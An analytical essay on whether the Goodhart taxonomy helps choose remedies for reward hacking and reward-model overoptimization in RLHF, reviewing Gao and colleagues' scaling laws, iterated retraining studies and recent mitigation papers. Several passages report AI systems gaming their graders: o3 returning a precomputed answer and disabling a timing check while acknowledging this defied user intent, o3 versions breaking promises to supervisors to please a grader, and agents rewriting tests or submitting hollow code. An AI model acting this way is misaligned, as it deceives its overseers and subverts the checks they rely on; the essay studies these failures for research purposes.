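Causal Goodhart predicts that selection will work better than intervention, but here selection did worse in two settings and about equally well in the third. However, training for length is not a clean intervention. Singhal and colleagues note that it also changed the answers in other ways, since it beat longest-of-eight sampling even with shorter answers. They add that the simulated judges may have favored length. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training lowered its win rate to 53 percent on general questions and 51 percent in conversations, which fits the extremal reading, in which some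 restraint helps.

Singhal and colleagues' tests of remedies suggest the opposite. Tripling the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF cut the average answer to general questions from 230 to 120 tokens, but barely changed the length in the other two settings. In all three, the judges preferred answers from the model trained with the weaker penalty. The researchers also tried changing the reward model's training data. One form of data augmentation lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to 0.35 on general questions, and lowered it in the other settings too, without making the reward model less accurate. No remedy worked everywhere, but they concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem. A category is supposed to tell a researcher which remedy to try, but they reached this diagnosis by trying remedies.

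Padding probably belongs to more than one category. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. If padding is mixed in this way, an experiment comparing naturally long answers with deliberately lengthened ones would produce a curve for each kind of question, showing how much extra length is worth. An engineer with those curves could set the correction without deciding whether the failure is extremal or causal. The taxonomy is still of some use, because it suggests making the comparison.

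### Sorting by hand

People who tried to sort everyday failures had similar trouble. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the four categories to agreement between people as a proxy for good reasoning and describes the difficulties. Some cases were easy to classify. If a manager rewards agreement and attracts yes-men, the failure is adversarial. If someone pushes everyone to agree because they believe agreement produces good reasoning, the mistake is causal.

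The hardest example to classify involved power. A well-meaning manager may notice that people agree more when the manager speaks forcefully, conclude that forceful speech is good communication, and use it more. The writer first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and invited readers to argue that it was extremal. Nobody in the example intends to deceive the manager, but people change their behavior in response to power. Whether this makes them adversaries depends on how much intent the adversarial category requires, and its definition doesn't specify that.

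The writer also felt that many of the causal examples could move to regressional, but didn't know why. Regressional and extremal cases seemed to the writer to be the same type of error at very different scales. A commenter proposed a sharper rule, that a regressional proxy fails as soon as someone optimizes it, while an extremal one works for a while first. The commenter's regressional example was emptying an inbox by automatically deleting all new mail, but under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions that is metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. Garrabrant told another commenter that regressional and extremal effects can't be completely separated, because regressional Goodhart is always present.

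The exercise still clarified the writer's ideas, with the causal category proving the most useful and the extremal one the least. But the writer was unsure of the remedy and offered only one rule, to respect people by giving them time instead of deference. That advice would be the same whichever category the failure belonged to.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* rejects regressional Goodhart as a form of Goodhart's law and calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. It also notes that the taxonomy defines some categories by statistics and the adversarial one by agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories cover every case without overlapping. Its author came to accept this mixture as probably the best one can do.

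The complaint about breadth matters for AI because it is unclear when a trained model counts as a second agent. In one of the post's examples, an agent learning to navigate a room risked penalties by staying inside but could end the exercise without penalty by walking out of bounds, so it learned to leave at once. The agent's behavior doesn't show which category this failure belongs to. If the agent is just the designer's optimizer, the failure looks extremal, which is how Krakovna and Kumar classified the boat that circled for points. If it is a separate agent responding to an incentive, it resembles the cobra breeders, and the failure is adversarial.

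Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described adversarial Goodhart as less clear than the other categories. He also argued that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. His paper on multiparty dynamics lists the single-agent failures as regressional error, the two kinds of extremal failure and causal error, and calls this list complete. The paper leaves adversarial Goodhart off the list and instead describes five ways several agents can cause these failures, from accidental steering to one agent taking control of another's reward.

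This reduction simplifies the categories, but it doesn't show which remedy will work. In Manheim's overfishing example, each group sees only its local catch, and the whole fish population collapses when the total catch passes some limit. Suppose the limit is 10 tons and three fleets each take 4. The failure is extremal because the system changes regime past a threshold. Yet each fleet is far below that threshold, and capping each at 5 tons would change nothing, so the fleets need to coordinate. Manheim acknowledges that limiting each agent's optimization doesn't prevent failures that arise from their interaction.

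### Would two people choose the same category?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* ends by proposing to sort a list of known examples into the categories. It suggests using the public collection of AI systems that gamed their specifications, Wikipedia's examples of perverse incentives, and the cases in a paper on learned optimizers. If several people sorted the same examples independently, the results would show how far the categories depend on who applies them. More than seven years later, no one seems to have published such a study of the Goodhart categories.

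Studies of other taxonomies give some idea of how reliably researchers could assign failures to Goodhart categories. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark made up of AI agents' actions, three graduate students with a background in agent safety labeled 50 unsafe runs using complete written definitions. Their labels matched the benchmark's final ones 82 to 86 percent of the time for the source of the risk, 80 to 88 percent for the harm, and only 60 to 72 percent for the failure mode, meaning how the agent went wrong.

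People can classify failures much more consistently with other categories. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 mistakes by automatic judges into seven root causes and agreed on 29. The paper attributes this agreement to defining the categories by concrete, observable behavior. The one disagreement was over a mistake that plausibly fit two categories.

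The Goodhart categories mostly concern things nobody can observe directly, such as whether a correlation is causal or what an agent wants, so we should expect agreement closer to the failure-mode figures in *ATBench* than to 29 out of 30, though only a direct test would settle it. Recent collections of reward hacking avoid the problem by sorting exploits by behavior. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) classifies them by the agent's strategy, such as fabricating the expected output, and lets one run belong to several categories. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) relies on evidence such as command logs and changes to protected files. It also records every category that applies, then picks a primary one by a fixed order of precedence.

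### When overlap matters

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the forms "often occur together, but defining them individually is useful". This is a reasonable defense of the categories as an aid to thinking. A team reviewing a new reward model can ask whether its scores are noisy, whether training will produce outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, whether the rewarded features cause quality and whether anyone benefits from gaming them. These questions are useful even if one failure turns up under two of them.

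When remedies are easy to combine, a team may not need to know which category a failure belongs to in order to choose one. More accurate preference data helps against noise and may also weaken a false association between length and quality, so a team that can't tell whether a failure is regressional or causal Goodhart can collect that data without deciding.

Listing every category that applies to a failure doesn't settle which remedy to use when a remedy for one category does harm under another. Limiting optimization, for instance, suits extremal Goodhart but needlessly gives up gains when noise is equal across options. In the padding experiments, a stronger KL penalty made answers less popular with the simulated judges, and a length penalty made a model less accurate. A team that applied both to be safe could end up with both problems. To decide, it would need to know how much of the loss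 comes from each mechanism, which the list doesn't show. A precedence rule wouldn't show this either. It lets a benchmark count each exploit once, but the category it ranks first may not be the one causing most of the damage.

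## What did the categories add to OpenAI's overoptimization study?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tracked how a language model's quality rises and then falls as it optimizes a reward model, and they found formulas that fit the curves. This came close to measuring how much each kind of Goodhart effect lowers quality. They used the four categories only in the discussion, to interpret the formulas. As far as the paper shows, the categories did not shape the experiment. But they do appear in two predictions, one about retraining reward models and the other about models that manipulate their reward, and researchers have since gathered evidence on both.

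### A reward model in place of people

Human judgments are expensive, and a study like this needs many of them because the effects are small. Gao and colleagues instead treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true goal. This "gold" model came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

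One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The rise and fall in gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

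The design also leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people really want. For example, labelers may choose answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation.

### Two formulas found by trial and error

The KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers used its square root, d, as the distance the model had moved. The gold score starts at zero and then follows one of two curves:

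best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises and β how soon it turns down. Under best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

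Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several on their data. For reinforcement learning, a version with log(1 + d) would have behaved more sensibly near zero, but it extrapolated worse. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which raised d from about 2.4 to 3.2, and the formula, which did not draw on the categories, predicted the new gold scores well.

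Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, a form of the regularization that Garrabrant had recommended for extremal Goodhart. A model at a given distance from the original had the same gold score whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at each distance, so the proxy overstated the gold score by more. The researchers warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments. In this experiment, an engineer who had diagnosed extremal Goodhart and added a KL penalty would have gained nothing over stopping early. The researchers did not connect this result with the taxonomy.

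### Matching the categories to the coefficients

Gao and colleagues start with regressional Goodhart and prove that, in the simple noise model, a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. (*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends a version of this result to other kinds of noise, as long as very large errors are rare enough.) In their experiments, the proxy score rose roughly linearly with d. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would also rise linearly, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional loss. If the proxy gained 1.5 points per unit of d and α were 1, a third of the apparent progress would be noise.

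Such noise can't make the gold score fall, so they expected extremal Goodhart to cause most of the fall and attributed β mostly to it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which they took as a sign of greater robustness.

OpenAI's researchers gave causal Goodhart, as in their answer-length example, no coefficient of its own because they expected it to look regressional in their data. They left out adversarial Goodhart because they did not consider their models powerful enough to manipulate a proxy. The formulas therefore separate at most two groups of losses, and even a perfect fit of α and β would not distinguish a regressional loss from a causal one.

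Even the division into two groups is doubtful for reinforcement learning. In the simple noise model, a more accurate proxy should make the gold score rise more steeply. Yet Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and attribute all the improvement to β. It seems more likely that α doesn't measure noise alone than that a reward model a thousand times larger is no less noisy.

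In the reinforcement learning formula, the size of each term also depends on the unit of KL divergence. Take the invented values α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 6, which give a gold score of 6 − 4.30 = 1.70. Measuring the same KL divergence in bits, with base-2 logarithms, multiplies every distance by 1.2, and refitting the curve gives α ≈ 0.89 and β ≈ 0.33. The gold score is now 6.44 − 4.74, which is still 1.70, but the supposedly extremal loss has grown by 0.44 although the model hasn't changed. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because both of its terms keep their values when the unit changes. For reinforcement learning, however, α and β describe the curve well but don't divide the loss into two natural parts.

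### The forecast about retraining

The most prescriptive passage in the paper concerns iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect fresh human feedback and train a new reward model on it. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same for each new reward model, and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. A total distance d divided into k equal rounds then gives

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

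so retraining adds β·d·log k. The table continues the invented example.

| Rounds (k) | Distance per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.34 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.03 |
| 6 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 7.66 |

With one round, the model goes well past the curve's peak, at a distance of about 4.5. With four rounds, each round stops while the score is still rising, and the total score reaches 5.03. But the formula can't hold for every number of rounds, because by twelve rounds it gives more than α·d = 6, the score with no β loss. Gao and colleagues knew that it would fail beyond some number of rounds and left finding that number to others.

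"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that retraining doesn't affect any Goodhart effect captured by α, such as the regressional kind. A developer could therefore retrain more often if most of the loss is extremal, or spend the money on a more accurate reward model if most of it is regressional.

But the calculation doesn't depend on the labels. If the β losses were called adversarial instead of extremal, retraining would still add β·d·log k. A developer who had fitted the two coefficients could decide whether another round was worthwhile without knowing the Goodhart categories. The claim that retraining doesn't affect regressional losses also assumes that α stays constant, which is questionable. Collecting fresh feedback usually adds to the training data, and in the same paper more training data gave better gold scores. If the additional data made the reward model less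 noisy, retraining would reduce regressional losses as well.

The extremal label does give a reason to expect retraining to help. If the proxy fails because the language model now writes responses unlike any the proxy was trained on, then judgments of those new responses are the right data to collect. A developer could use this argument without fitting any coefficients, provided they could tell that the failure was extremal. Gao and colleagues did not need it to find the remedy, since they cite earlier work that had already used fresh feedback in this way.

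### What happened when others retrained

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most direct follow-up, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 410-million-parameter language model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This agrees loosely with the formula, in which each round also adds less than the one before. In the invented example, the second, third and fourth rounds add 1.66, 0.97 and 0.69.

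The details fit less well. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the feedback so far and restarting the language model from its original version every time. The reward models got closer to the gold model as data accumulated, so the coefficients probably did not stay constant. Because the language model restarted each time, the distances from separate rounds also can't be added together.

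Another tested option, which continues each round from the last round's language model, comes closest to Gao and colleagues' assumption about distance, and it did worst. Once a model had overoptimized badly, it did not recover in further rounds, and the average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth round. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. Under Gao and colleagues' own formula, bad results add up if each round runs far past the peak. Retraining therefore helps only if developers stop each round in time or start again from the original model.

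Wolf and colleagues did not use the category names and never fitted the log k formula, so we can't tell from their results whether regressional losses survived the retraining. To find out, someone would have to estimate α separately in each round and check whether it changes.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower test. The researchers trained a language model to reply to patients in counseling conversations, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. The researchers collected this and other exploits, made about 15,000 new training pairs in which the response with an exploit was marked as worse, and added them to the original 30,000. Then they retrained the reward model and started again.

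As before, the reward kept rising while the score on a separate counseling benchmark rose and then fell. Most of the exploits were new. The retrained reward model was 78.6 percent accurate on test pairs, compared with 78.5 percent for the old one. The new pairs came from an automatic judge and the old reward model's scores instead of fresh human judgments, so the procedure differed slightly from the one in the forecast. Still, the result supports Gao and colleagues' assumption that a new reward model may be about as easy to exploit as the last, and suggests that correcting known exploits one at a time is a poor way to lower β.

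### How well the formulas have held up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The fit therefore doesn't show that the logarithm is right. These methods also have no separately trained proxy whose slope a researcher could compare with α.

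Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer an explanation of the early rise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can then gain at most σ√(2K), which is why the gold score initially rises in proportion to d. A second limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, and the lower of the two limits applies.

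They tested the second limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score for their smallest proxy, although a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how their coefficients changed with the amount of data. The new theory gives developers a clean rule for setting the KL budget, which should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Its derivation doesn't use the Goodhart categories. However, the theory predicts a ceiling rather than the fall that Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal effects, so it doesn't replace that part of their interpretation.

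Another finding from 2022 now looks less secure. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that reward models with the same error on test data would be equally robust to optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that compare two short stories and write out a verdict, with or without reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight comparisons, language models trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. Training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2 percent accurate also gave better results than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 percent accurate. The ratings depend on one gold model, and a small check with a different judge was inconclusive.

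Gao and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance whether the language model being trained had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues, using reasoning judges, found that a model with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320 and one with 8 billion around step 130. They counted training steps instead of KL distance, so the two results don't strictly conflict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result closer to Gao and colleagues'. For models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that a stronger panel rejected grew at a similar rate.

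### Models that manipulate their graders

Gao and colleagues wrote that AI systems might become capable of adversarial Goodhart, which they defined as the model actively manipulating the proxy. Their formulas might then break down, so they advised caution in extrapolating from them and listed the question as future work.

By that definition, the day had come by June 2025. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled a step needed to measure its running time. When asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one research task. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

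Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart is stricter, since it requires an agent with a different goal. A model could exploit a scoring bug out of habit, without having any goal that involves the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a goal in versions of o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

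| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. In both columns, the documents set the leadership's wishes against the grader's, and the late version mostly followed the grader's. Højmark and colleagues don't try to establish whether such a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Either way, it is much closer to being a second agent than anything Gao and colleagues trained.

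No one knows yet whether the formulas fail for such models. Aouad and colleagues' good fits don't answer the question, because the team selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model, which could not learn to manipulate anything. To find out, someone would have to repeat the gold-model experiment with a model like the late version of o3 and a gold score that it could not reach or influence.

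The adversarial label does matter for retraining. METR warns that penalizing the reward hacking a monitor catches will also encourage hacking it can't detect, and recommends fixing the loophole in the scoring instead. Fresh human feedback could have the same effect if raters mark down only the manipulation they notice. Wang and colleagues similarly worry that a language model and a repeatedly updated evaluator may settle into a better-hidden form of reward hacking. Collecting more feedback on the model's latest outputs is sensible for an extremal failure, but it could make an adversarial one harder to see. Swapping the label would therefore change the remedy, although Gao and colleagues did not take the argument that far.

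## How often do papers that propose remedies use the category names?

Nobody seems to have published a count, but the text around citations of the taxonomy shows how papers use it. In 2025 and 2026, papers mostly cited it as a reference for Goodhart's law or to label a result. In the passages discussed below, no author gives a category as the reason for choosing a remedy, though one comes close to using a category to rule out an approach. Many other papers express similar ideas in different words, which makes the taxonomy's influence harder to judge.

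### What a count would involve

Anyone counting should set the rule before reading any papers. They might take the first fifteen method papers from 2025 and 2026 that a search for "reward hacking mitigation" returns, search the full text of each for the four category names, and record how the paper uses each name. A paper may use a name to explain a result or limit a claim, as the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues does, or to justify its method.

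Choosing papers by searching for "Goodhart" would bias the sample toward those most likely to cite the taxonomy. Counting the category names in each paper would also be misleading, because two of the four names have other uses in machine learning. For example, "adversarial" describes a training technique in both *IR³* (2026), which includes a method called adversarial reward shaping, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which builds on adversarial training.

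*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) both list the 2018 paper among their references, but finding out what they cite it for requires reading the text of each paper.

Fifteen papers are also too few to show that method papers hardly ever use the category names. If 18 percent of all method papers used one, a random sample of fifteen would still have about a 5 percent chance of including no paper that did. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent with the same confidence would take 59 papers, none of which used a name. A small sample could still show that the names are not routine.

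### What authors cite the taxonomy for

Some papers cite the taxonomy only as a source for Goodhart's law. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which studies models that learn to exploit gaps in regulations, cites it alongside Goodhart's own work for the law's popular wording. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) cites it for the same purpose.

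Two papers cite the Goodhart taxonomy as earlier theory but disagree about what it achieved. Singha (2026) writes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that theoretical work, including the taxonomy, has formalized the problem of reward hacking. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the taxonomy separates cases without fully formalizing the law.

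Other papers do use the category names. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) is about AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. For example, a model may write that it will read each file individually but then load them all in one batch. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text which it had done. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the correlation between the reward and what the designer wants breaks at the optimum. In a remark, it then calls this theorem a case of regressional Goodhart.

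The label is doubtful, because in the simple noise model a higher proxy score still means a higher goal value on average. Causal Goodhart may fit better, since training can improve the promise without improving the behavior. But the choice of label has no practical effect here, because an auditor who wants to know how the model read the files has to look at its actions as well as its text in any case.

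*Metis AI* (2026) comes closer to practical guidance. It describes tasks in which opponents keep adapting to whatever the AI system does, and cites the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law to describe the structure of the problem. It concludes that no fixed metric can work, because the target changes in response to measurement. The label matters here because, if the problem were extremal, a fixed metric might be acceptable as long as nobody optimized it too hard. However, *Metis AI* classifies tasks rather than proposing a remedy, so a count of method papers would exclude it.

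*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the category names most explicitly, defining three of the four and giving a programming example of each. Its causal example is a model that has to add unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Good code tends to have such tests because careful developers write both. A model can write passing tests without doing the careful work, so the number of tests goes up but the code is no better. The example closely follows the original definition of the causal category.

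Its other definitions are looser. In its regressional example, an agent pushed hard to make code fast produces code that nobody can maintain, because speed and quality stop going together under that much pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that extremal. The paper applies the extremal label to 2,243 runs from the Terminal Wrench collection in which agents submitted hollow implementations that satisfied the checker. One could equally call these runs causal, since the agents passed the check without doing what it was meant to verify. A detector could flag a hollow implementation under either label.

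| Paper | Main contribution | Category named in the passage | What the taxonomy does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* | Study of a failure | None | Reference for the law |
| Mittal and Gupta | Remedy | None | Reference for the law |
| Singha | Remedy | None | Reference for earlier theory |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Theory | None | Earlier theory to improve on |
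| *The Compliance Gap* | Theory and benchmark | Regressional | Labels a theorem |
| *Metis AI* | Classification of tasks | Adversarial | Explains why fixed metrics fail |
| *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* | Detection method | Regressional, extremal, causal | Labels kinds of failure |

The table includes only papers that cite the taxonomy or define its categories, so it can't show how rare such uses are. Counting how often the names appear would probably overstate how much papers agree on what they mean. Two papers in the table use "regressional" for a correlation that breaks down, which is closer to what the 2018 paper calls "extremal".

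### A remedy with its own list of failures

Mittal and Gupta cite the taxonomy once and use none of its four names, yet they sort failures carefully and match each with a remedy. They study an old proposal for making AI agents curious, which is to reward an agent whenever its model of the world gets better at prediction. An agent could fake such progress in several ways. Mittal and Gupta therefore measure its prediction error on a fixed source of examples that it can't choose or alter, which they call a sealed audit, and set

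reward = previous error − new error

If the error goes from 2.0 to 1.5, then up to 1.8 and down to 1.4, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the overall improvement of 0.6. The agent gains nothing from a roundabout route, because it loses reward whenever the error rises. In practice the designer has only a finite sample of audit examples, so the total reward can exceed the true improvement, but by no more than 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between sample error and true error for any model the agent could become. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

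They then break the assumptions one at a time. If the designer drops the negative rewards, the same sequence yields a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.6, and an agent can keep collecting reward by forgetting and relearning the same facts. If the designer measures progress on data the agent selected, the agent can choose data that exaggerates its progress. In their experiments, this overstated progress by a factor of about 40. If the agent keeps receiving exact scores on the same small sample, it can overfit to that sample. An attacker that did this exceeded the 2Δ limit in all 20 runs, but never did so when the designer scored it on fresh subsamples or revealed less information, such as by rounding the scores.

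One can translate these failures into Goodhart categories. Tuning to the sample is regressional, since the attacker selects for luck as well as skill. The other two both look causal, because the agent raises the measure by a route that leaves its real performance unchanged. But the designer has to keep the negative rewards in one case and take the choice of data away from the agent in the other, and couldn't tell which remedy to use from the label "causal Goodhart" alone. Mittal and Gupta find the remedy by checking which assumption of their theorem has failed.

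### Classes based on what happens to the goal

The four categories describe how a proxy fails, whereas Majka and El-Mhamdi classify Goodhart effects by what happens to the goal as the threshold on the proxy rises without limit. In the benign class, proxy and goal become uncorrelated among the selected options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak class, the expected goal value stays below some level short of the maximum. In the strong class, it falls to the minimum.

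As in the simple noise model, the proxy is the goal plus a discrepancy. Earlier theory, including El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, had assumed that the two are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the discrepancy to depend on the goal. When both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more, the expected goal value of options above a high threshold m is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. Take a = 1 and b = 0.5. With no covariance, the expected goal value is about 67 percent of the threshold. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 62 percent, and one of −0.3 raises it to 78 percent. In all three cases more optimization still improves the goal, so the effect is benign.

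The outcome is much worse in the other example, where the goal follows an exponential distribution and the discrepancy has a thick tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. A very high proxy value is then nearly always due to the discrepancy, so selecting for it also selects for a low goal. The expected goal value falls in proportion to a power of the proxy threshold. If a parameter describing the tail is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal value to a quarter, and if it is 4, to an eighth. The higher parameter means a thinner tail, so the goal falls faster here when extreme errors are rarer, whereas thicker tails do more harm when goal and discrepancy are independent.

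These classes cut across the four categories. Regressional Goodhart is benign if the goal and the noise are both normal and independent, but weak if the noise has a long tail. A developer has good reason to limit optimization only when the tail is long. The class is therefore a better guide to the remedy than the mechanism is, provided the developer can find out which class applies. That is difficult because in practice nobody can observe the goal or the discrepancy directly. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying which kinds of task tend to produce heavy-tailed errors, as a guide for practitioners.

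Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, already base a recommendation on such classes. They argue that general-purpose AI systems plausibly fall into the strong class by default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they conclude that a limit on optimization is necessary. The argument would not support a limit if they expected benign effects, so their recommendation depends on the classification, as published recommendations rarely depend on the four categories. Whether the strong class is the default depends on tails and correlations that nobody has measured for such systems.

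### The same ideas under other names

Defenders of the taxonomy could reply that researchers use its ideas without its vocabulary. This reply has some merit, since each category has a rough equivalent in recent papers.

Researchers usually refer to regressional Goodhart as noise or overestimation. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* attributes reward hacking to overestimates in the proxy. Researchers refer to extremal Goodhart as out-of-distribution behavior, meaning behavior unlike the examples a model learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) looks for the best policy that stays within the distribution.

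The papers describe causal Goodhart as spurious correlation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws a causal diagram in which features such as length and style influence the learned reward but not the true one, and proposes a reward model designed to filter them out. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

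The terminology is more confusing for adversarial Goodhart. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls it the Goodhart regime when an agent games a fixed evaluation, and the Campbell regime, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, when an agent makes its own outputs harder to evaluate. The second agent most resembles Garrabrant's adversary, but it falls outside the "Goodhart" regime.

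This translation is fairly easy for five of twelve method papers from 2025 and 2026, judging by the passages that set out their problem or method. The twelve came from searches for "reward hacking mitigation" and similar phrases. Three of the five are the papers on overestimates, out-of-distribution policies and apologies. The other two, *IR³* and *HARVE* (2026), blame features that accompany hacked answers, which is close to causal Goodhart.

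Two papers could each fit either of two categories. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model that can't get enough reward by solving programming problems starts rewriting the tests, which brings the same reward more easily. This is causal or adversarial, depending on whether the model counts as a second agent. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives "reward misgeneralization" as the cause, a term that could cover both unfamiliar outputs and spurious features.

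The remaining five describe the problem too generally to translate into a category. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *PIRA* (2025) refer to flaws that a model exploits. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which concerns image generators, and *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) start from an imperfect proxy that stops tracking the goal after a while. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) starts from models that raise a proxy in ways developers don't intend. These descriptions all follow from the popular wording of Goodhart's law.

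This sorting is a matter of judgment. It also doesn't provide the missing count, because a paper that states its problem in general terms may still name a category elsewhere.

Authors can also explain a failure more precisely than any category does. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The model's accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent, almost entirely because the share of responses with an answer line in the required form fell from 90 to 11 percent. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256-token limit on responses, so the responses reached the limit before the answer, which was supposed to come at the end.

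The failure is causal because citations and jargon are signs of expertise rather than causes of it, and extremal because training pushed length to its limit. Sahoo and Shenk propose rewarding correctness or the presence of an answer because they noticed that their reward did not penalize leaving the answer out. They could not have learned this from either category.

### What the translation says about influence

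The distinctions between Goodhart categories are useful if researchers rely on them, even under other names. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* relies on one such distinction without using the category name. Its method removes information about features that don't affect the true reward, which would be a strange response if the problem were inputs unlike the model's training data.

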